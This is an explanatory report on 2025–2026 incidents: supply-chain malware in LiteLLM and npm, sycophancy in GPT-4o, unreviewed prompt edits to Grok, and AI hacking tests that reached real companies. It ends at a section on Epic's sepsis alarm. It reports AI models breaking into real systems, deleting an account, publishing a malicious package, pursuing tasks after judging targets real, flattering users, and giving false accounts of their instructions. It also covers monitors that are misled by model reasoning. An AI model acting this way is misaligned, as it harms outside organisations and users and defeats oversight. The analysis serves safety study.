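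FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them had version requirements that allowed the malicious releases. A package meant for use in other programs normally accepts a range of versions so that it can work alongside other packages and receive fixes, so the figure doesn't show that the developers were careless. An application developer could choose a good package that relied on LiteLLM, whose developers relied on a respected security scanner, and still run the attackers' code.

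### Packages that spread the attack themselves

In May and June, attackers used malware that could spread from one developer to the next. When a developer installed an infected package, the malware stole the credentials for any packages the developer maintained, then published infected versions of them. Aikido (2026) attributes the original malware, Mini Shai-Hulud, to TeamPCP, which later released the malware's code publicly.

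On 11 May the malware reached TanStack, a widely used collection of packages on npm, the main package index for the programming language JavaScript. SC Media (2026) reports that the wider wave affected more than 170 packages with over 518 million combined downloads. The download count shows how popular the packages were, not how many machines were infected.

OpenAI was among the organisations affected. Its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) confirmed that the malware had reached two employees' devices and stolen a limited amount of credential material from internal code repositories. Those repositories also held the certificates that prove an application comes from OpenAI. The company replaced the certificates as a precaution and required Mac users to update their OpenAI applications by 12 June. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, altered its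 software or misused the stolen credentials.

A wave of attacks in June used a malware variant called Miasma. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) reports that a malicious extension for a code editor gave attackers control of a GitHub account, which they used to infect 32 packages. No Red Hat product contained the infected versions. According to SC Media, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories, and the malware used the configuration files of AI coding assistants to run again later. SC Media's survey of the period also includes a malicious package that an AI agent published during a test.

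### What each safeguard would have stopped

The simplest protection is a lock file, which records the exact version of every package and a checksum for each file. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so a changed file no longer matches it. A project with a lock file from before 24 March would not have installed the malicious versions of LiteLLM unless someone updated the lock file while they were available. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, used fixed versions and was unaffected.

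Fixing the version number would have been enough to avoid the malicious LiteLLM releases, because the attackers used new numbers. The Trivy attack shows why developers also need checksums. According to SOCRadar, TeamPCP redirected 76 of the 77 version labels for one Trivy component to malicious code. A pipeline that requested an old version by its label could therefore receive the attackers' code. However, a checksum can't help a developer who first records it from a malicious file.

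A waiting period protects people who do want new versions. PyPI gives the example of an installer that ignores anything published in the past three days. That would have blocked both malicious versions of LiteLLM, which PyPI quarantined within three hours. OpenAI was already introducing this kind of delay when the TanStack attack occurred, but the two affected devices didn't have the settings yet. OpenAI says those settings would have prevented the download.

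Waiting creates a serious risk when the new version repairs a security flaw, because publishing the repair can show attackers where the flaw is while everyone who waits remains vulnerable. A hospital that delayed ten urgent repairs a year by three days each would be exposed for up to 30 days a year to flaws that attackers may already know about. PyPI therefore recommends combining the delay with a scanner for known flaws, and notes that two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the delay for security repairs by default. Waiting also works only if somebody discovers the malware in time, and malware that stayed inactive for a week would outlast a three-day delay.

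Stolen publishing credentials are less useful if they expire quickly. PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature gives an approved build pipeline a token for immediate use instead of a password that works for months. This would have stopped the LiteLLM attackers from using an old stolen token. FutureSearch claims it would have prevented the attack, but the malicious scanner was running inside the pipeline, where it might have stolen a fresh token. The TanStack attackers took a short-lived token from the memory of a running build, according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026). Projects therefore also need to keep scanning and publishing in separate environments, as LiteLLM's developers decided to do after March.

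A signed build record states which source code and pipeline produced a file. Users who required one from LiteLLM's normal pipeline could have rejected the March versions, because the attackers had uploaded them directly. But this would have worked only if LiteLLM had issued such records for its earlier releases and users had checked them. The malicious TanStack packages would have passed the same check. Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026) points out that they carried valid signatures and build records, because the attackers had used TanStack's own pipeline.

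LiteLLM later had the same problem. After March, its developers adopted Trusted Publishers, rebuilt the pipeline with isolated environments and began signing their Docker images. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that on 21 October this pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0. A signature proves which person or pipeline published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless. The developers withdrew the version the same day, so a three-day wait before installing new releases would have kept it out.

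A software bill of materials lists every component in an application, including packages that other packages brought in. It wouldn't have blocked any of the malicious packages, but it lets an organisation quickly find out whether it has an affected version. Without such a list, staff have to search old build logs, and LiteLLM published scripts to help them do that. The list also needs to cover developers' tools, because a list for the FutureSearch engineer's project alone would have missed the plugin in the code editor.

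Model files can carry malicious code too. Developers have long saved models in Python's pickle format, and a pickle file can contain instructions that run when someone opens it. A model downloaded from a stranger may therefore run the stranger's code before anyone uses the model. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them. It would not have helped against the LiteLLM attack, which used ordinary program code, and a model saved in a safe format can still contain a backdoor learned in training.

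## Faulty changes to ChatGPT and Grok in 2025

Attackers had to steal access to publish the malicious versions of LiteLLM, but an AI company's staff already have the access they need to change its chatbot, and their changes can reach every user within a day. They can train the existing model further or edit its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.

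In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users. In May someone edited the instructions for Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In July, after another update, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler.

The dates below come mainly from the companies. OpenAI gave its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes xAI's statement on the May edit, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the one on the July update. Times are Pacific.

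| | ChatGPT, April | Grok, May | Grok, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Rollout on 24 and 25 April | 14 May, about 3:15 a.m. | 7 July, about 11 p.m. |
| First complaints | Users, by the weekend of 26 and 27 April | X users and a reporter, 14 May | X users, 8 July |
| Diagnosis | Fault clear on 27 April, probable causes published on 2 May | Cause published late on 15 May | Fault noticed on the morning of 8 July, cause published late on 11 July |
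| Reversal | New instructions late on 27 April, old model restored over the next two days | Replies stopped within hours | Replies switched off on 8 July, after 16 hours |

### How user ratings entered GPT-4o's reward

OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024. Each one involved new post-training, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April 2025 update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

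An invented example shows how an extra signal can reverse the ranking of two answers. A user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. Answer A explains the flaw, and answer B praises the plan and mentions the flaw in passing. The existing signals give A a score P of 0.8 and B a score of 0.6. Users like praise, so the rating score U is 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B. If w is the weight of the ratings, the total reward is:

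R = (1 − w) × P + w × U

| Weight of ratings | Answer A (explains the flaw) | Answer B (praises the plan) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Once w passes one third, training favours the flattering answer, even though nobody has decided that flattery is good. The example also shows how testing changes one at a time can mislead. Suppose two changes each shift 0.2 of the weight to signals that favour agreeable answers in the same way. Either change alone leaves A ahead, but together they put B ahead. OpenAI describes a similar effect in its update, which combined changes to user feedback, memory and data freshness that had each looked beneficial individually. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

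Ratings are usually a fair proxy for what users need, since a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong. But training favors any answer that scores well, including answers that people like but that serve them badly. Users also tend to rate an answer soon after reading it, before they can see the results of following it, such as a failed business. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published days earlier, blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better target, but it is much harder to measure.

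OpenAI called this diagnosis an "early assessment". It did not publish an experiment that removed only the rating signal, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown. The account is still unusually detailed. Willison (2025), who had found OpenAI's shorter account "relatively thin", compared this one to a good report on a service outage.

### Why OpenAI released the update

Researchers call this kind of flattery sycophancy, and it can be more harmful than it sounds. OpenAI says the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a Bloomberg test in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and it supplied them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

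Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions to check personality and skills such as mathematics and coding. The results generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported.

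OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk for some time, but none of the release tests measured it. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' vague unease, which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in the reward. A model trained to earn good ratings will probably score well on them, so the test shared the reward's flaw and could not serve as an independent layer of defence.

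The testers' unease did not point to a specific fault, and a company that cancelled every release over such unease would lose many good updates. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch briefly to investigate the concern with a test that didn't depend on whether people enjoyed the answers. For example, staff could have written a few hundred prompts in which the user is wrong or about to do something rash, and compared the old and new models' answers.

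### The edit that evaded review

According to xAI, the instructions added to Grok in May told it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then answered questions about baseball, cartoons and a photograph of a dog by talking about South Africa. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, with first documenting this on the day of the edit. CNBC Africa reports that CNBC reproduced the behaviour from several accounts.

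The computer scientist Jen Golbeck also tried Grok with a picture from a dog show. She told Newsday (2025) that someone had evidently hard-coded the response, because chatbot answers usually vary and these made nearly identical points. She thought the person had also made a mistake that caused the response to appear far too often. If she is right, the mistake exposed the edit, much as runaway processes exposed the malicious LiteLLM release. An edit that affected only questions about South Africa would have looked like an ordinary opinion and could have lasted much longer.

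Grok told users that it had been instructed to discuss the subject, but by the next morning it denied this to CNBC. Neither answer is good evidence of its instructions, because a model can produce a false account of them.

xAI already had a review process for changes to the prompt. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes its admission that the process "was circumvented in this incident". Something similar had happened in February, when Grok's instructions told it to suppress criticism of Musk and of President Trump. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said then that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. The company therefore had more than two months' warning that one person could alter the running chatbot alone.

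After the May edit, xAI promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and set up a team to monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

### The July update, and what outsiders could check

Less than two months later, xAI gave a different kind of explanation. It said a change to the software that prepares Grok's input had accidentally brought back old instructions. xAI says it removed parts of the instructions in a series of experiments and found three lines responsible. These were instructions not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. As a result, xAI says, Grok echoed hate speech in some threads instead of refusing to join in.

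Other people's text could therefore steer the model, as the email did in the EchoLeak attack, but in this case the operator's own instructions helped. Musk instead wrote that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". That explains only some of the posts, because Engadget reports that Grok sometimes mentioned the Nazis without any prompting.

Outsiders could easily confirm what Grok had posted and roughly when, but not the cause. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison points out that the line about political correctness did not appear in the history of prompts that xAI had published since May. Readers of that history could not tell when the old instructions had last been in use or how they returned. xAI also did not publish the results of its experiments, and nobody outside the company could rerun the same version of the system.

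A different change might have contributed. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the weekend of 4 July xAI added a published instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 5 July, Grok repeated an antisemitic claim about Jewish leadership of Hollywood studios, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). The update that xAI blames came two days after that post and so can't have caused it.

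xAI maintained that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement that the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* reproduces. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison (2026) quotes on a page of notes about xAI, found that hard to believe, since a small change to the prompt does not push other companies' models into Nazism. He cited no test that put the same lines into several models. Still, a prompt can only bring out behaviour that the model is capable of, and better training might have made Grok refuse whatever its instructions were.

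The accidental return of old instructions is a plausible cause of the sudden increase on 8 July, but it does not fully explain Grok's antisemitism in general. The claim that old instructions returned also relies on xAI's own account.

### Safeguards against a deliberate edit and a faulty update

The person who made the May edit bypassed a control. According to xAI, the July update had a side effect its makers did not expect. Some safeguards work against only one of these problems, and others work against both under certain conditions.

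| Safeguard | Deliberate edit in May | Faulty update in July |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a second person | Stops it, if nobody can change the running system without approval | Helps only if the reviewer can see that old instructions will return |
| Behavioural tests before release | Help only if every edit has to pass them | Help if they use the complete system and realistic threads |
| Gradual rollout | Limits the harm only if every edit has to go through it | Limits the harm while staff look for faults |
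| Published instructions | Reveal the edit, if publication is automatic | Reveal the old lines, if the published text is exactly what the model receives |
| Monitoring and rollback | Work whatever the cause | Work whatever the cause |

Access control matters most for the May edit. A written rule that two people must approve a change is of little use if one of them has a password that bypasses it. Under least privilege, only the release software could make changes, and it would reject any that lacked a second approval. Emergency repairs need a faster route, but the software can still record who used it and alert someone else immediately.

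A reviewer who read only the code changed in the July update might have seen nothing wrong, because the harmful lines were already elsewhere in the system. The software could have assembled the full text that Grok would receive, shown the reviewer how it differed from the previous version, and tested Grok with that text on a set of hostile threads. The same check would have exposed the May instruction if the editor had been unable to bypass it.

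None of this protects users from a change that the company's leaders want. The published line about politically incorrect claims may well have passed every internal review. Golbeck worried more about how easily the people in charge of a chatbot can manipulate the version of the truth it gives. Users depend on outside testing and on seeing the instructions to protect them from that.

### Gradual rollout, monitoring and rollback

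A gradual rollout gives a new version to a small share of users, then to more if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a fault appears in one reply in 1,000. If the replies are independent, the fault has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 replies and about a 95% chance in 3,000. A popular chatbot produces that many replies quickly, so even a very small first stage can contain examples of a rare fault, though a person or an automated check still has to recognise them.

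Members of Congress wrote in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, that Grok had repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour. If the new version had answered only 1% of posts, it would have repeated the trope about once an hour. Staff might have taken longer to notice, but far fewer people would have seen Grok's antisemitic replies.

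A slower rollout of the GPT-4o update might have achieved little by itself, because the A/B test was already a first stage and its measures favored the faulty update. OpenAI promised an extra "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try a model and comment on it. Comments can reveal problems that ratings miss, but volunteers may differ from ordinary users. For example, few of them may ask for advice during a personal crisis.

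Both companies could undo a change quickly once they decided to. OpenAI first edited the system prompt, and the edit took effect long before the full rollback. Restoring the earlier model took around 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid destabilising the service. Editing the prompt is a useful emergency measure because it is fast, although it leaves the model's training unchanged.

The July update casts doubt on the round-the-clock monitoring xAI had promised in May. The company says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but the update stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. Even if staff noticed only at noon, they left Grok running for another three hours. A rule allowing the person on duty to switch off replies at once and investigate afterwards would have shortened the delay. xAI then said it would block hate speech before Grok posted it. Such a filter can limit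 the harm from deliberate edits as well as errors.

### Which promises the companies kept

The companies have released little public evidence about how they review changes internally. In the July 2025 letter, members of Congress asked xAI which checks it had added since the May edit and what tests it ran before updates. Outsiders can't answer either question by using the chatbot, but an independent auditor could by trying to change a test copy of the prompt without approval.

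Published instructions are easier to check. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a review from that November, found that xAI regularly released the full text of Grok's prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta offered no such transparency for their leading systems. Willison (2026), however, called Anthropic the only major AI company to publish the prompts of its chat products. xAI's GitHub page still listed a public collection of Grok prompts in September 2026, but this doesn't prove that the collection matched what Grok was receiving. In July 2025, Willison had suggested publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes into use, because publication by hand was "clearly not adequate".

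xAI did use the collection within days of the July failure. Grok 4, a newer model, had searched the web when users asked for its surname, found a joke in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and repeated it. It also sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions about its own. xAI posted the corrected instructions, so readers could see exactly what it had told the model to do differently.

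Even complete prompts show only part of what shapes an answer. The Decoder describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Further training or other controls could have caused this. GPT-4o's flattery came mainly from training, so publishing its prompt would not have revealed the cause.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. These promises address the failure better than a general commitment to more testing. Their value depends on how bad a result must be to stop a release, which OpenAI did not specify in either of its two accounts.

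xAI's record shows why that matters. It released Grok 4 the day after it had to switch off Grok's replies, and Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted the missing documentation a week later. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a summary of its safety tests, is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. At about the same time, xAI adopted a safety framework with a limit of 50% on a measure of dishonesty. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical essay, the company released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that this was not a serious concern in a model meant for programming. There may be something in that argument, but a limit that a company can waive whenever a model exceeds it does not block releases.

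### Flattery in newer models

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from that November, reports tests of both deception and sycophancy. The results give no reason to think that flattery declines as models improve. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* compares them with those for Grok 4:

| Model | Sycophancy rate | Deception rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
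| Grok 4.1, with reasoning before the answer | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.1, without it | 0.23 | 0.46 |

The rate of sycophancy, defined here as agreeing with users who are clearly wrong, roughly tripled. The Decoder suggests that the effort to make the model more emotionally intelligent may have made it more sycophantic. That would resemble the GPT-4o update, in which OpenAI was also trying to improve the model's personality. The figures can't establish the cause, but they do show that xAI measured the problem and still released the model.

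xAI has since changed its training. Its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) explains that a language model judges how serious any bad behaviour in an answer is, including sycophancy and overconfidence, and that training lowers the answer's reward accordingly. In the business plan example, a penalty of 0.1 would reduce the flattering answer's score from 0.72 to 0.62, below the honest answer's 0.68. However, the judge's verdict is another stand-in. If the judge misses a subtle kind of flattery, training can still reward it, and a release test that uses a similar judge may miss it too.

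Later model cards under the company's new name, including SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, have sections on sycophancy, so measuring it has become routine. The company runs these tests itself. To compare companies, independent testers would have to put the same questions to each chatbot as the public receives it, with its system prompt and memory switched on, and repeat them after every update. OpenAI found that memory made GPT-4o's flattery worse in some cases, which a test of the model alone could miss.

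## AI tests that reached real organisations in 2026

In 2026 several companies found that their models had attacked real organisations during hacking tests in which every target was supposed to be fictional. Tests of hacking ability can do direct damage because the model has to attack something, unlike a test for flattery, which can let a faulty chatbot through if it is badly designed but harms nobody itself.

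Developers run these tests to find out what safeguards a model needs before release. The tests are usually capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Testers often switch off the filters that block hacking in the public product to measure the most the model can do. Anthropic acknowledges in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that removing these filters is safe only if the test is properly contained. Most such tests are therefore meant to run without an internet connection.

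### An open connection that nobody had checked

Anthropic's report, published on 30 July, describes three incidents in tests built by Irregular, an outside security-testing company. Anthropic's instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed.

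| Model | What it did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Lost access to its target and entered someone else's machine | Collected credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs | Downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted a user account |
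| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI | 15 outside systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Lost access to its target and scanned about 9,000 others | Broke into one company's systems |

The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January and came to light in August. The earliest of the other three happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. No alarm alerted Anthropic to any of them. It began looking on 23 July because OpenAI had just disclosed a different kind of failure, in which its agents left a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests the same day, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The two victims it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

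Before July, Anthropic had mostly reviewed samples of test transcripts after the tests had run. Six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. Testing the network would have been far more effective, because the connection was presumably open in every run of an affected test, whether or not the model used it.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no other case as serious. The result is useful evidence that the four incidents were exceptional, but it depends on Claude's ability to recognise such cases.

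### Whose job it was to check

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the name clash to "human oversight". Its staff normally check that a fictional company doesn't share a name with a real one, but they missed a little-known web address. Irregular also says the problem came from a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different one. Irregular's post deals mainly with the name clash, which may explain the difference, but it remains unclear how many of Irregular's tests had an open connection.

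CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular argues some tests need internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Since other tests must block access, the developer and the contractor have to agree in writing which setting applies to each test and who checks it. Irregular now plans a clearer process for recording each test's set-up.

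Separate checks by both companies would catch more open connections than one check, but if each company assumes that the other has checked, neither will catch any. Congressman Casar (2026) asked Anthropic who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network logs, and whether anyone at either company had seen unusual traffic before 23 July. He wrote on 2 September that Anthropic's reply to his first letter had not addressed the question about unusual traffic. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, which is sensible but doesn't explain who was supposed to prevent the problem.

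The statement that Claude had no internet access did not add a second barrier, because it relied on the same assumption as the missing check and was false whenever a barrier was needed. It may even have increased the risk by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation.

### Several developers, one contractor

Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar problem, according to OpenAI (2026). An OpenAI model had exploited a real website with the same name as a fictional target and used credentials it found to operate the site.

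Meta disclosed its own incident on 5 August. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta's explanation that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a model internet access. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports, citing an unnamed source, that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed the victim's internal systems. Google later reportedly acknowledged an incident in tests with Irregular.

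Irregular says all its customers' disclosures stem from the same underlying issue, and that different models attacked the same real web address. Opus 4.7 found accounts in its victim's system that Anthropic suspects other AI models had left. One small company with weak security may therefore have suffered repeated break-ins because several developers bought the same test.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have separate safety teams, but sharing a contractor exposed them to the same mistake. Suppose each contractor has a 5% chance of leaving a network open in a given year. If three developers use three contractors whose mistakes are independent, the chance that all three developers are affected is 1 in 8,000, compared with 1 in 20 if they share one contractor. Sharing also lowers the chance that at least one developer is affected, from about 14% to 5%, and a discovery by one customer can help the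 others, as happened with OpenAI.

So the developers need their own checks on whatever contractor they use, but they don't necessarily need different contractors. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) made a similar point about Meta in a published letter. Although Meta had blamed Irregular for the open connection, the office questioned Meta's own containment, its detection of unusual activity and its rules on who may approve a test with reduced safeguards.

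### Misconfiguration or disregard of scope

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. The models had been set a hacking task and given false information about their surroundings, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat what they found as part of the exercise. Irregular also saw nothing notable in the models' behaviour, because the site in its main case was easy to break into.

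One critic, thezvi, argued in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that the important failure was one of alignment, meaning that the model did not act as its developer would want. In this view, Claude should have recognised that it was attacking a real target and alerted Anthropic. thezvi also blamed poor infrastructure and monitoring.

By September, Anthropic had moved much closer to the critics' position. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. After further experiments, it identified two faults in the models: they interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task, and they kept pursuing it even when this could cause harm.

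The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each piece of information from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly made that judgement in its written reasoning for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the moment before the model committed to publishing the package. Adding signs that the internet was real increased the share of replays in which the model described it as real from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead about 45% of the time, about as often as before. It dropped its original route to publication only when the text explicitly stated that the system was on the public internet.

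Opus 4.7, by contrast, described the company as real in its reasoning but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added a notice that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which the model interacted with the company's site fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining interaction was reading. A direct note from the operator reduced the share to zero. Clearer instructions would probably have prevented this attack, which supports the view that the people who set up the test share the blame.

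The July report described it as somewhat encouraging that the internal research model stopped after recognising a real company. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

Replays have limits, because the model starts from a history of actions it has already taken, and other language models graded many of the results. Even so, Anthropic's revised view is more convincing than its first, partly because it reflects worse on the company. Anthropic also admits that it was a mistake to train Mythos 5 without exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It left them out partly because employees found the version without them more usable. Anthropic chose the version people liked despite weak signs of a problem in other tests, as OpenAI did with its flattering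 update to GPT-4o.

Both explanations can be true, because either a closed connection or a more careful model would have prevented the harm. The open connection matters more for test design, because developers run these tests to find out how a model will behave and so can't rely on its good judgement to keep the test safe. The model's behaviour matters more to people who will use it later. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public products would have blocked the attacks, but Casar objects that nobody outside the company can verify this without the logs.

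### Checks, monitors and a way to stop

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the test is isolated. This is the most valuable of the proposed remedies, because it would have revealed the open connection whatever the model did. A simple connection test can't find an unknown flaw in the barrier, so Anthropic also wants testers to have the model look for weaknesses under close human supervision. Testers should also confirm that the task can be solved, because in two of the four incidents the model looked elsewhere after its intended target had stopped working.

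Anthropic now wants every prompt to state which systems are in scope, and to say "do not access the internet" instead of claiming there is no access. This wording is clearer, but it doesn't enforce the restriction. A reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing in the model's input, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The security roundup summarised by SC Media also concludes that prompt restrictions can't reliably contain an agent on their own.

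Dummy credentials look real but give no access to anything outside the test, which limits what a model can do if it finds them. They would have helped in the Mythos 5 test, where credentials in the exercise gave real internet access, but they can't protect an outside company that has left its own passwords exposed.

Live monitoring of hacking tests is difficult because, as Irregular points out, the logs are full of attacks and ordinary security software flags the permitted ones too. Reading the model's reasoning doesn't solve this. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, because it accepted the model's description of the situation as a simulation. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Network traffic is a better signal in an isolated test, where any connection to the outside is a fault and false alarms are few.

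A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows the benefit of monitoring network traffic. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and models from OpenAI and another company went beyond the permitted scope in 19 cases. The evaluation began on 25 July. On 28 July, security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. According to EDRM (2026), AISI found no resulting harm. Three days is a long time for an agent to act out of scope, but much less than the months that passed in Irregular's tests.

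An alert is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so one person can't watch a whole run. Each shift needs someone who can end the test without asking either company's management. Anthropic's new monitor blocks a suspicious action and ends the task before alerting a person.

A model also needs a way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task when its target became unreachable, and tried seven more times later, but a fault in Anthropic's software made the command fail. In replays, when the internal research model had a working way to give up without penalty, it always did so soon after losing its target. Providing a working way to stop is easy and might have prevented two of the break-ins.

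### Telling the victims, and restarting the tests

Most of the delay in telling victims came from slow detection. Anthropic identified the first three incidents on Friday 24 July and notified the affected organisations the following Monday, although it was still trying to reach one of them on 30 July. By September it had notified all affected parties. AISI detected its incident much faster, but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, six days later.

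Even a weekend's delay matters when credentials have leaked, as with the LiteLLM theft. A contract between developer and contractor could set a deadline, such as 24 hours after detection, and name who has to contact the victim. The first notice could be brief, with details to follow, because early accounts can be incomplete. Anthropic's early account of the Opus 4.7 case, for instance, did not mention the deleted user account. OpenAI has promised clearer notification procedures, but the practices that Anthropic published for outside testers in August set no deadline for telling victims.

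Anthropic paused outside groups' hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended higher-risk training exercises for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks. By 31 August Anthropic had resumed both kinds of hacking test under the new rules, along with most of the training. Some high-risk exercises remained paused until staff could review them or a better monitor was ready.

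Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR can therefore examine what is unclear from the companies' own accounts, including who was supposed to check the connection.

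## The Epic sepsis alarm in hospitals

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a sepsis alarm built by the software company Epic Systems before independent researchers published a check of how well it worked. Epic's main product is the electronic health record, where staff enter test results, notes and orders. In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used its software, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

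In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that associates each hour of delay with a 4% increase in mortality. The early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, also occur in many other illnesses, so doctors can miss sepsis or recognise it late.

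An alarm can help only if it changes what staff do. It has to go off before a doctor suspects sepsis, someone has to examine the patient, and the examination has to lead to earlier treatment. If the doctor has already ordered antibiotics, the alarm only adds work.

Epic built the first version of its model on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model gives each input from the health record a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score that sets off an alarm.

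### The 2021 validation

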